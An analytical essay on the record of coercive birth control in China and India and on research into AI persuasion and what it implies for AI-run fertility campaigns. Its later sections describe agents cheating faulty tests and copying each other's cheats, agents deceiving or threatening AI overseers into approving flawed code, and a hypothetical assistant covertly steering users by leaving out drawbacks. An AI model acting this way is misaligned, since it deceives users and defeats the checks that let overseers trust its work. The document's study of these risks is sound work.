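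*The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* applies synthetic control to the years 2011 to 2020 and estimates an average gain of 1.16 births per 1,000 people, or about 1.6 million births a year, with a declining trend. This gain suggests that the limits had been preventing births. At the same yearly rate, 35 years of limits would have prevented roughly 55 million births. This figure is very rough, because some couples in the 2010s were having a child they had long waited for, while couples in the 1980s wanted more children and the limits probably held them back more.

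| Estimate | China compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official study | Straight line from 1950–70 | 338 million births, 1970–98 |
| Goodkind | Vietnam | 360 million people by 2015 |
| Goodkind | 16 countries | 520 million people by 2015 |
| Goodkind, one-child era only | 16 countries | 400 million people by 2015 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, 1970s campaign | Mix led by India | 85 million people by about 1980 |
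| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, one-child policy | Mix led by South Korea | No significant effect |

The two sides' estimates for the 1970s are close, at 73 and 85 million people. The first decade of enforced limits therefore probably lowered births a great deal, although the same campaign also included later marriage and free contraceptives. For the decades after 1980, an effect of zero and an effect of 400 million both look unlikely. The leaders came close to their goals. Population growth was 1.57% in 1975, slightly above the 1971 targets, and the population was about 1.25 billion in 2000, compared with a ceiling of 1.2 billion.

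### Could voluntary means have done as well?

The economist Amartya Sen compared China with Kerala and Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. Between 1979, when China announced the one-child policy, and 1991, the total fertility rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China, from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala and from 3.5 to 2.2 in Tamil Nadu. Sen credited women's education, paid work and health care. In a 2015 passage that Goodkind quotes, he wrote that China's decline too was "less related to compulsion and much more to reasoned family decisions".

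Goodkind objects that Kerala is an outlier with very high education levels. Adding Tamil Nadu helps because its schooling was less exceptional. But neither state was free of pressure, since Kerala had vasectomy camps and both had sterilisations during the Emergency. The comparison also starts in 1979, after the steepest part of China's fertility decline. It is good evidence that China could have reached two children per woman by 1991 without a one-child limit, but not of what would have happened without the coercion of the 1970s.

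China also tried removing quotas while keeping the limit on births. According to Gietel-Basten and colleagues, the national programme officially moved away from targets in 1995 and began to let couples choose their contraceptives. In 1998 the United Nations Population Fund started a project in 32 counties whose officials agreed to drop birth quotas and targets for contraceptive users. An American government team visited in 2002 and found some relaxation there, and no evidence that the fund had knowingly supported forced abortion or sterilisation. But couples who exceeded the limit still had to pay a heavy fee, so the project could show whether officials could work without quotas, but not how many children people would have had if the state had left them alone.

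### Eight million operations and the Indian birth rate

India's mass sterilisations had little visible effect on its birth rate. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, compared birth rates in 1971–76 and 1976–81. The rate fell in every state, but the number of sterilisations made no visible difference. This comparison could easily miss an effect, because the operations reached about 8% of couples of reproductive age, many of whom had already finished having children, so any effect would have been only a few per cent.

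Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, used a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households and found no average fall in births in the districts where sterilisation rose most. Couples there who already had two or more children before 1976 later had slightly more than expected, especially if they had no son. Singh and Vincent suggest that some hurried to have another child in case the campaign came back. The finding is fragile because the survey did not count children who had died or left home, and because the results suggested fewer births when Singh and Vincent measured the share of couples sterilised instead of the increase from the year before. In either case, the effect was small for a campaign of that size.

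India's fertility rate still fell decades after the mass round-ups had ended, from 3.4 in 1992 to 2 in 2019–21, according to New Lines Magazine's *India’s Family Planning Still Relies Mainly on Female Sterilization*.

### Vaccines and government doctors

Government doctors had performed the operations, and health workers had recruited people by misleading them. Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, cites a four-state survey from the time, which found that recruiters quietly told hesitant clients the operation could be reversed. Several economists have since asked whether people stopped trusting public medicine as a result.

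Pelras and Renk measured coercion by how far each state exceeded the central government's sterilisation target. A state that performed twice as many sterilisations as its target, as Uttar Pradesh roughly did, scores 1. They used a 1982 rural survey to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village, and tested whether the difference was larger in states with higher scores. Comparing siblings controls for anything constant within a family, such as the parents' schooling.

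For each extra point of coercion, a child's chance of having received any vaccine fell by about 14 percentage points, from an average of 75%. The chance of having received the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus fell by 7 points, from an average of about 20%. Hospital births fell by 6 to 10 points, but the average was only 8%, which suggests that the estimate is imprecise. With just 16 states to compare, only the result for any vaccine is statistically reliable in comparisons both between siblings and within villages.

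Loss of trust is a plausible explanation. Clinics and staff had not declined more in the high-coercion states, and mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so they do not seem to have cared less about their children's health. The published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), uses district data and again finds a substantial drop in vaccination. The suspicion may have lasted. When polio spread across northern India in 2002, some families believed the vaccine drops were secretly meant to sterilise their children.

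Using a national survey from 2015–16, Sur found that forty years later, people in states with an average level of excess sterilisation used public health care 18.6 percentage points less than they would have with none. Average use across the whole sample was 44.2%. People in the affected states also had less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones, most of whom have no formal medical qualification.

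To test for causation, Sur used each state capital's distance from New Delhi. Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest near the capital, so distance predicts how many people a state sterilised. The method works only if distance had no other effect on later health care. Sur found no link between distance and population growth, income or earlier sterilisation numbers. But northern and southern India have differed in many ways since 1976, including how well their governments run clinics, so the long-run estimate is less convincing than the comparison of siblings.

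### A rise in murders

Singh and Vincent also studied police records from 199 districts between 1972 and 2013. They compared changes in crime after the campaign between high-coercion districts, where the share of couples sterilised grew by more than the median in 1976–77, and the rest. In the high-coercion districts, murders rose by 8 per million people a year (17%) relative to the others, and reported rapes rose by about 7 per million (33%). Property crime did not rise comparably. The gap in murders remained statistically detectable until 2006.

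The result for murder is more reliable than the result for rape, since police rarely miss a killing. The rise in reported rapes was concentrated in states with more police, so part of it may reflect better recording. It also shrinks when larger districts are given more weight. The records begin only four years before the campaign, so there is little data to check whether the districts were following the same trend beforehand.

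Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and threatened their sense of masculinity. Later surveys partly fit this, since in high-coercion districts more people accepted violence against wives and men were less satisfied with their lives. But the average man sterilised in 1976–77 was about 35, so by the 1990s he was older than most people arrested for murder. For the campaign's effect on men to explain later murders, fathers or communities must have passed something on to younger men, which nobody has observed directly. A link between the campaign and later murders is credible, but the reason for it is uncertain.

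### Missing girls and missing workers

China's birth limits made an old preference for sons more harmful. Couples allowed only one or two births had fewer chances to have a son by luck, and they could use ultrasound and abortion to make sure of one. The 2010 census recorded about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The limits were not the only cause, since South Korea also had a surplus of boys for a time without any birth limits.

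China's population would have aged anyway as fertility fell, but the limits made it age faster. At first, having fewer children meant fewer dependants for each worker, which helped the economy. Those small generations are now of working age and have to support the much larger ones born before them. Whyte reports in *Be Careful What You Wish* that deaths exceeded births by 850,000 in 2022, the first year of the present decline, and that the party now treats the outcome it once worked for as a potential crisis. Some parents also lost their only child and were too old to have another.

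### Goals that changed and means that could not

| Country | Goal | Set | Reversed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fewer births | 1971 (first national growth goals) | Limits relaxed from 2014; national payments for births from 2025 |
| India | Fewer births | 1952 | Never reversed nationally; mass force ended in 1977, targets in 1996 |
| Singapore | Fewer births | 1966 | 1987 |
| Iran | Fewer births | 1989, after an earlier programme in 1967–79 | About 2012 |
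| Romania | More births | 1966 | 1989 |

Singapore, Iran and Romania each changed course after 21 to 23 years, less than the reproductive life of one woman. When Singapore changed course in 1987, a woman who had accepted sterilisation at 25 in 1975 was 37 and unlikely to have another child. Indian surgeons did not reverse vasectomies during the Emergency. When China offered free reversals in 2016, a woman whom officials had sterilised at 30 in 1983 was over 60.

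The fall in births is also hard to reverse. So few girls were born in China in the 1990s that the country now has fewer young women, and births could keep falling even if each woman had slightly more children.

Four of these five governments, or their successors, later changed the demographic goals they had once pursued with great confidence. Even a planner who cared only about population numbers would therefore have had good reason to choose reversible contraceptives over operations that were nearly always permanent.

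## How persuasive is AI today?

Posters and home visits left many couples in India and China unconvinced. An AI chatbot can answer each person's objections at any hour, and in recent experiments chatbots changed political opinions more than champion debaters did. Most of that change faded within months. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can change how many children people have.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

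The strongest evidence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

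In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI model, such as a version of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, because people may change their answers for reasons other than persuasion, such as having had more time to think.

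A persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. If the control group averaged 50 and the other group 60, the effect would be 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this would not mean that 10% of people had changed sides.

AI shifted agreement by about 13 points. The table shows how the human persuaders did.

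| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople, recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had every chance to do well. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, AI was also more persuasive, with 48% supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people.

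In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### Speed, length and false claims

For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

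Debaters took about a minute and a half to write some 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI therefore seems to win by saying more rather than by arguing more skilfully. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed opinions more. The test can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the researchers restricted both at once. The tie also offers little reassurance, since anyone who uses AI to persuade has no reason to slow it down.

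Many of the claims were false, but participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Hardly anyone can scrutinise 37 claims in 14 minutes, so we can't assume that AI won these contests by rational persuasion, even though it was told to provide information.

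AI's lead over people appears to be recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared how well an older Claude model and a video of a human advocate persuaded 5,198 people about immigration. They were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The human advocate appeared in a video rather than a conversation, so the two results are not directly comparable. But in an earlier study of 17 models, also led by Hackenburg, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.8 points of persuasion.

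AI models also seem to comply when asked to argue a political position. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and the chatbots did so in every conversation.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the proposals again. Among the 2,782 who did, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither AI nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

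About a seventh of one conversation's original effect on opinions thus remained. This suggests that participants had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Regular conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of repeated conversations between people and AI, notes that existing studies often measure opinions only once, straight after a single exposure.

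### Attempts to manipulate, and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured an AI's attempts at manipulation separately from its effects, because an AI can try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds without manipulating them. Their 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some talked to a Gemini model that was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

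In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. But the instruction to manipulate often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

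A low rate of manipulation therefore doesn't mean that a model has little influence, and frequent manipulation may have no effect.

Compared with the cards, AI had its largest effects on investments and its smallest on health. The smaller effect on health may offer little reassurance about family planning, because people may be no harder to persuade about health than about money. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model duller and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

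Indian participants differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pooled people who had received different treatments, so Indians may have been more willing to say yes regardless of what the AI did. Even so, results from Britain and America, where most of this research takes place, are a poor guide to how a campaign would work in India.

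### Would informed citizens have changed their minds too?

AI sometimes improves people's opinions by telling them something they didn't know. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI influence against deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. Organisers ask the citizens for their opinions before and after, to learn what the public might think if it had time to consider the subject properly.

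Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models about subjects from four earlier polls, which covered 65 proposals. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and did not instruct them to persuade. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. A control group that talked to the AI about travel showed no such pattern.

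Unlike deliberation, talking to AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

The benchmark can help spot a model that pushes people in an odd direction, but it compares only where opinions end up, not how they got there. If most informed women in a district would choose contraception, an AI that used false stories to frighten women there into using it could score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI may change minds through a process other than deliberation, and they advise against training models to do well on the benchmark. Their result is also weak evidence about a model instructed to persuade, since theirs had no such instructions.

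### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers usually pay people to discuss a subject they might never have raised themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that could attempt persuasion only when a conversation provided an opportunity. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began.

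For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
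|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in the share of people on the chatbot's side (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the message, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to prompt discussion of the subject. Those who did see it changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. The hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

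This is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion quietly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. But the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. The experiment is weaker evidence about governments, which don't have to hide what they want or wait for a chance to bring it up. Iran required couples to attend a class on contraception before they could marry, and a government could require a conversation with a chatbot in the same way.

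Nobody argued the other side in any of these experiments. If two equally persuasive systems reached the same people, one arguing for larger families and the other for smaller ones, their effects might largely cancel out. A government that controls the media can prevent this by blocking the opposing message. Iran's 2021 law, for example, bans cultural material that opposes its population policy.

### Vaccines, contraception and births

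A fertility campaign also has to change what people do, and changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions more than other approaches did, but didn't make them more likely to act.

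No published experiment seems to have tested whether talking to AI changes how many children people want or have. *Chatbots That Deliver Contraceptive Support*, a systematic review, found little evidence on whether chatbots affect people's knowledge or use of contraception, and none on whether they affect attitudes to it. Its one randomised trial asked 927 women in Japan who were planning a pregnancy about their knowledge of fertility and whether they intended to take the pill after giving birth. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* describes a study in which young adults in Kenya felt more confident discussing contraception after using a chatbot, but this doesn't show that chatbots influence decisions about having children.

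The best trials of AI persuasion on a lasting health decision concern the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in Shanghai and Anhui province. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to a chatbot had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of those without. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 of the 1,294 girls in the chatbot group had received the injection.

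*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a less impressive result with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Three minutes with a chatbot made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their child, but three minutes of reading government health material worked at least as well. After 45 days, only the reading still affected parents' intentions, and neither approach had increased the number who reported a vaccination.

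Part of the difference may come from what each team compared the chatbot with. The Chinese parents without a chatbot got only the usual local publicity. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who worked on the later trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". But his team made parents spend three minutes on the government material, which many would not do at home.

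The Chinese chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. About three-quarters were willing before the trial began, although very few girls had been vaccinated, so the chatbot probably helped willing parents to act. Similarly, many of the couples surveyed in Uttar Pradesh in the 1970s wanted no more children but were not using contraception. An AI adviser might help couples like them, which is much easier than persuading a couple who want a third child to stop at two.

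Booking a vaccination is also a much simpler decision than choosing how many children to have. Couples make that choice together over several years, and it depends on their money, housing and health as well as their beliefs. The effect of a single conversation could easily fade before they decide.

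## Does the history apply to an AI that wants to change how a population behaves?

The history applies closely to a government that uses AI to meet a birth target, because that government still has the police, benefits and officials that earlier campaigns relied on. It applies less closely to an AI that tries to change the birth rate on its own judgement. Such an AI would have no police, but it could repeat some of the mistakes that led officials to use police.

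### The same assistant in two campaigns

Suppose a country has a total fertility rate of 1.3, and 20 million of its people use the same AI assistant every day. They ask it about money, health, flats and quarrels with their partners. Among them are Ana and Joseph, who have two children and don't want a third.

In the first case, the government sets a target of 1.6 within five years and orders the company to help. About three women in ten would each need to have one more child than they otherwise would. The assistant starts to praise large families when Ana asks about holidays, and mentions the birth bonus when Joseph asks about the household budget. Every month the ministry receives a count of the couples who have changed their minds. If the count is too low, the ministry can cut benefits for smaller families or stop supplying contraceptives, as earlier governments did. It could also demand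 the names of women who have asked the assistant about abortion.

AI could also make the government's orders harder to evade. Chinese village officials reported false numbers to avoid fighting their neighbours, and Romanian doctors recorded some illegal abortions as miscarriages. An AI assistant that kept accurate records would give people no such protection unless its developer had trained it to refuse these orders.

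In the second case, nobody sets a birth target. The company has trained the assistant to improve its users' lives in the long run. The assistant infers from surveys and forecasts that the country will be poorer and lonelier with so few children, and that few parents regret having theirs. When people ask about having a baby, it begins to leave out some of the drawbacks. The company didn't ask for this and may not notice.

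| | Government using AI | AI acting on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Ministers | The system's own calculation |
| Means besides talking | Benefits, laws, police | Whatever tasks people have handed over to it |
| Who could stop it | Voters, courts, the company | Mainly the company, if it notices |

The second case is hypothetical, but software can influence people without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to persuade him of this. They also discuss recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks might improve its score by making its users more predictable, for example by showing them extremist material. Burtell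 and Woodside say it is unclear whether this happens in practice, but they cite a simulation in which a recommender changed how users' preferences developed.

A campaign for births could start in a similar way. If new parents used the assistant more than other people, and the company trained it to increase use, training might favour answers that encourage people to become parents. This could happen even if the system had no view about what is good for the country, although the long delay between a conversation and a birth makes this route unlikely.

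### A goal that honest work cannot reach

A district officer with a fixed quota and too few willing couples can do little to meet it except put more pressure on the unwilling ones. An AI system is in a similar position if it has a measured goal that it can't reach honestly.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what AI agents do in that position. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check.) The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

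Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 lone agents when they were given that sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 team agents when it was removed. Indian health workers with sterilisation quotas behaved much like the cheating agents when they recruited men over 50, whose operations counted fully towards the quota but prevented few births.

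The cheating also spread. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, nearly always one marked as rejected. The rejected code may have shown them a method they had not thought of. Warnings from an honest agent helped more than the reviewer's rejections, cutting cheats in one experiment from 54 to 18 out of 84, but they worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat.

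These experiments differ greatly from influencing a human population. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents fooled a test rather than a person. Cheating did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. It is not inevitable either, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

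The experiments show that several current models will break an explicit rule to meet a measured goal, and that when one succeeds this way, others can copy it. This would matter for the birth campaign if copies of the assistant could read records of which conversations had worked. If one copy exaggerated the birth bonus and got a good result, thousands of others might then do the same.

### Refusals and forecasts

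If an assistant were trained to raise births, Ana's refusal would probably count as a failed conversation. Indian officials at least had to explain to themselves why women turned down the contraceptive loop, and they blamed ignorance and rumour. Training would adjust the next version of the assistant to get more agreement from people like Ana, without anyone having to explain why she refused. Her reason, that the family lives in two rooms, would count only as an obstacle.

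The choice of measure would also affect the methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that information changed opinions more than actions. In the same study, a combination of strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel later, increased petition signing the most. A system scored on births instead of opinions might therefore come to rely less on information.

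The assistant's forecasts would probably be better than Song Jian's projections for China, but even accurate forecasts can't determine what to aim for. They can estimate the number of workers per pensioner in 2060, but not how much crowding or lost income Ana should accept to raise it. The assistant could also leave out other remedies for ageing, such as higher productivity, as Song's group left out the social harms. AI itself may raise productivity by an unpredictable amount, which makes a birth target based on the costs of ageing especially uncertain.

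### An AI has no police

An assistant can't arrest Joseph or take Ana to a hospital. Any power it has beyond talking depends on the tasks people give it. If it files the couple's benefit claims, it could delay the claims, and if it books medical appointments, it could make a vasectomy hard to arrange. Threatening to do either would be coercion even on Nozick's narrow account, because carrying out the threat would leave the couple worse off than if the assistant had done its job.

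*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents could persuade, deceive and coerce one another. In three of the five scenarios, one agent asked an AI overseer to approve something that the rules gave the overseer grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent which kind of influence to use. For coercion, they also gave it tools to impose penalties.

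Instructing agents to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, instructing them to persuade by 19 and instructing them to coerce by 6. Part of each increase may have come from persistence, because these agents could keep trying after a rejection and the agents in the comparison group could not. False claims influenced overseers more than threats, which they usually recognised. Overseers named the coercion in 80% of the rejections that followed a threat.

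Smith and colleagues forbade the agents in the persuasion group to make things up, yet 57% of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when agents were not instructed to influence the overseer. This is the closest either experiment comes to a slide from persuasion into something worse, though the figure does not show whether the agents turned to false claims after honest arguments had failed.

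The small effect of coercion is a poor guide to how people would respond to it. The targets were AI models, which don't have children to feed or neighbours to fear, and each conversation involved only two agents. The false claims are more relevant because they concern the persuader's behaviour rather than the target's reaction. But the agents that made them had been told to influence someone, so the claims are better evidence about a government's assistant than about one that starts a campaign by itself. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude models hardly ever made threats, even when the researchers told them to coerce.

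If an assistant without police powers did escalate, it would be more likely to lie than to use force. Hardee and colleagues would count lying as coercion too.

### Faster mistakes and faster corrections

A company can change an assistant's instructions in an afternoon, whereas Singapore, Iran and Romania each took more than twenty years to abandon a goal. That speed could prevent a great deal of harm, as long as somebody notices the mistake. Velez and colleagues argue that a company has to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. This is a useful check on a company with competitors, but a much weaker one if the government orders the campaign and blocks rival assistants.

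Mistakes would also spread faster. India's vasectomy camps started in one district of Kerala, and officials elsewhere could see the results before copying the camps. An update to the assistant would reach all 20 million users at once. Burtell and Woodside warn that directly persuading millions of people could change mass opinion quickly, and that political institutions may be unprepared. Correcting the assistant would not help a couple who had already had a child they would not otherwise have chosen.

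### What if the AI persuades enough people?

Officials turned to stronger measures when persuasion left them short of a target, so a sufficiently persuasive AI might remove the main reason for coercion. Suppose the ministry now wants 600 of the district's 1,000 couples to have another child. Posters and a payment have won over 450, so the assistant has to persuade 150 of the 550 still refusing. If it succeeds, the officer meets the target and has no reason to threaten anyone.

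The couples would have to stay persuaded long enough to have the child. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about a seventh of the effect of one conversation remained five to ten months later. If decisions about children faded at the same rate, then even if the assistant convinced all 550 available couples, only about 79 of the 150 the district needs would still want another child months later.

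This calculation is only an illustration, because the experiments measured average opinions, not how many people kept to a decision. Even strong feelings may not change what people do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional, personalised letters about climate change and found that they increased empathy, but found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour. With today's systems, a campaign for births would probably still miss its target, and the ministry would have to choose between lowering it and using stronger measures.

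Suppose that a future assistant can change minds permanently and wins over 400 of the 550. That makes 850 couples, far more than the 600 the ministry wanted. The ministry might stop there, or it might raise its target to 900, which would leave it 50 short again. Those 50 would have to come from the 150 couples who had resisted the posters, the money and the AI. They would be a small minority with few allies, like the women whom health workers coerced in Peru, and the assistant could help convince everyone else that they were selfish.

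A very persuasive AI would make force unnecessary only if the government accepted a limit on its goal. Even then, it would be unclear whether the 850 couples had chosen freely.

### Does influence that few can resist respect choice?

Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "hypersuasion" for AI's pervasive ability to shape and limit people's capacity to decide freely and independently. On this view, an assistant can threaten Ana's freedom without forbidding anything. She can still stop at two children, and may feel the decision is hers, but the assistant has selected what she hears and steered her towards an answer somebody else wanted.

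*Sophistry on steroids* (McKenna, 2025) calls Floridi's position too alarmist. McKenna argues that people evolved to look for signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, so there may be a limit to how persuadable they are. He based this partly on studies that found AI about as persuasive as people. AI has since beaten champion debaters, but most of its effect faded, which fits McKenna's view better.

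McKenna also asks what would be wrong with an AI that persuades people by giving them good reasons. Someone who changes their mind after hearing sound arguments about tax from a chatbot has responded sensibly to evidence. A high success rate is not enough to show that a persuader disrespects people. A good mathematics teacher convinces nearly every pupil that there is no largest prime number without limiting anyone's freedom.

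But the pupils can check the proof, and there is no good argument on the other side. There are good arguments both for and against having a third child, and an assistant could give Ana ten true and relevant reasons for it without mentioning the ten against. McKenna worries mainly about this imbalance across a whole society. Only a few organisations can afford to build such systems, and they could dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of reasons that people draw on when they discuss an issue. People might respond rationally to the arguments they had heard, but hardly anyone would have heard a fair sample.

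*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if a system can make almost any claim convincing and is not reliably truthful, Ana's being convinced by its argument is no longer good evidence that the conclusion is true. She would have reason to doubt her change of mind even if the assistant happened to be right. The paper assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes. The problem would be smaller if developers managed to make such systems reliably truthful.

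Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them may not protect them much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when an AI shopping assistant tried to persuade them. When the researchers labelled those products and warned participants that the assistant would promote some of them, 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assistant simply listed the sponsored products first, 26.8% chose one. People would probably be more careful about having a child than about shopping, but a notice that the ministry sponsors the assistant would be weak protection.

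A campaign could also have a large effect on the country without changing most people's choices. If the assistant led one woman in ten to have one more child, the total fertility rate would rise from 1.3 to 1.4. Few women would have grounds to complain of manipulation, but whoever controlled the assistant would have gained a power over the country's future that voters had not granted.

An assistant can persuade almost everyone and respect their choice if they have also heard the case against and would still agree after learning how and why it persuaded them. If it persuaded 95% of people on a question as personal as having children, that would be a good reason to check whether those conditions held.

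### What refusals told governments

In the five campaigns, people's refusals gave governments information they lacked. This suggests a further danger, that a very persuasive system could remove that information along with the resistance. This is an inference from the history, and no experiment has tested it.

Indian women's rejection of the loop and Singaporean women's dislike of the IUD were signs that the method was bad, while Chinese villagers' resistance to the one-child limit was a sign that the goal itself was too demanding.

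Suppose India had used an assistant that could talk almost any woman into keeping her loop. Insertions would have kept rising. Officials judged the programme by insertions, so they would have had even less reason to investigate the unsterilised devices and hurried doctors. In the birth-rate example, Ana and Joseph refuse because they live in two rooms and can't find a nursery place. If enough couples refuse for these reasons, the government may build homes and nurseries. But if the assistant persuades them to have the child anyway, the ministry meets its target while the family still lives in two rooms without a nursery place.

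There are good objections to this argument. Governments often ignored or misread refusals, and India's voters stopped the mass sterilisations only after millions of operations. A signal that works so slowly and after so much harm is not worth preserving for its own sake. An AI could also provide a better signal by asking millions of couples why they don't want another child and reporting their answers, for example that most mention rent.

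But the assistant would have to ask before it started persuading, because afterwards the answers would partly reflect its persuasion. In the shopping experiment, participants the assistant had persuaded valued their choices at least as highly as those who chose without persuasion. The sponsored products may have been just as good, or the assistant may have changed how people judged them. A ministry that surveyed contented parents after a successful campaign would have the same difficulty.

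Losing users' objections would matter most if the AI were acting on its own judgement. A government that misreads its citizens can still lose an election, but if nobody knows that the AI is running a campaign, those objections may be the only outside evidence that its idea of a good life is wrong.

### The cost of saying nothing

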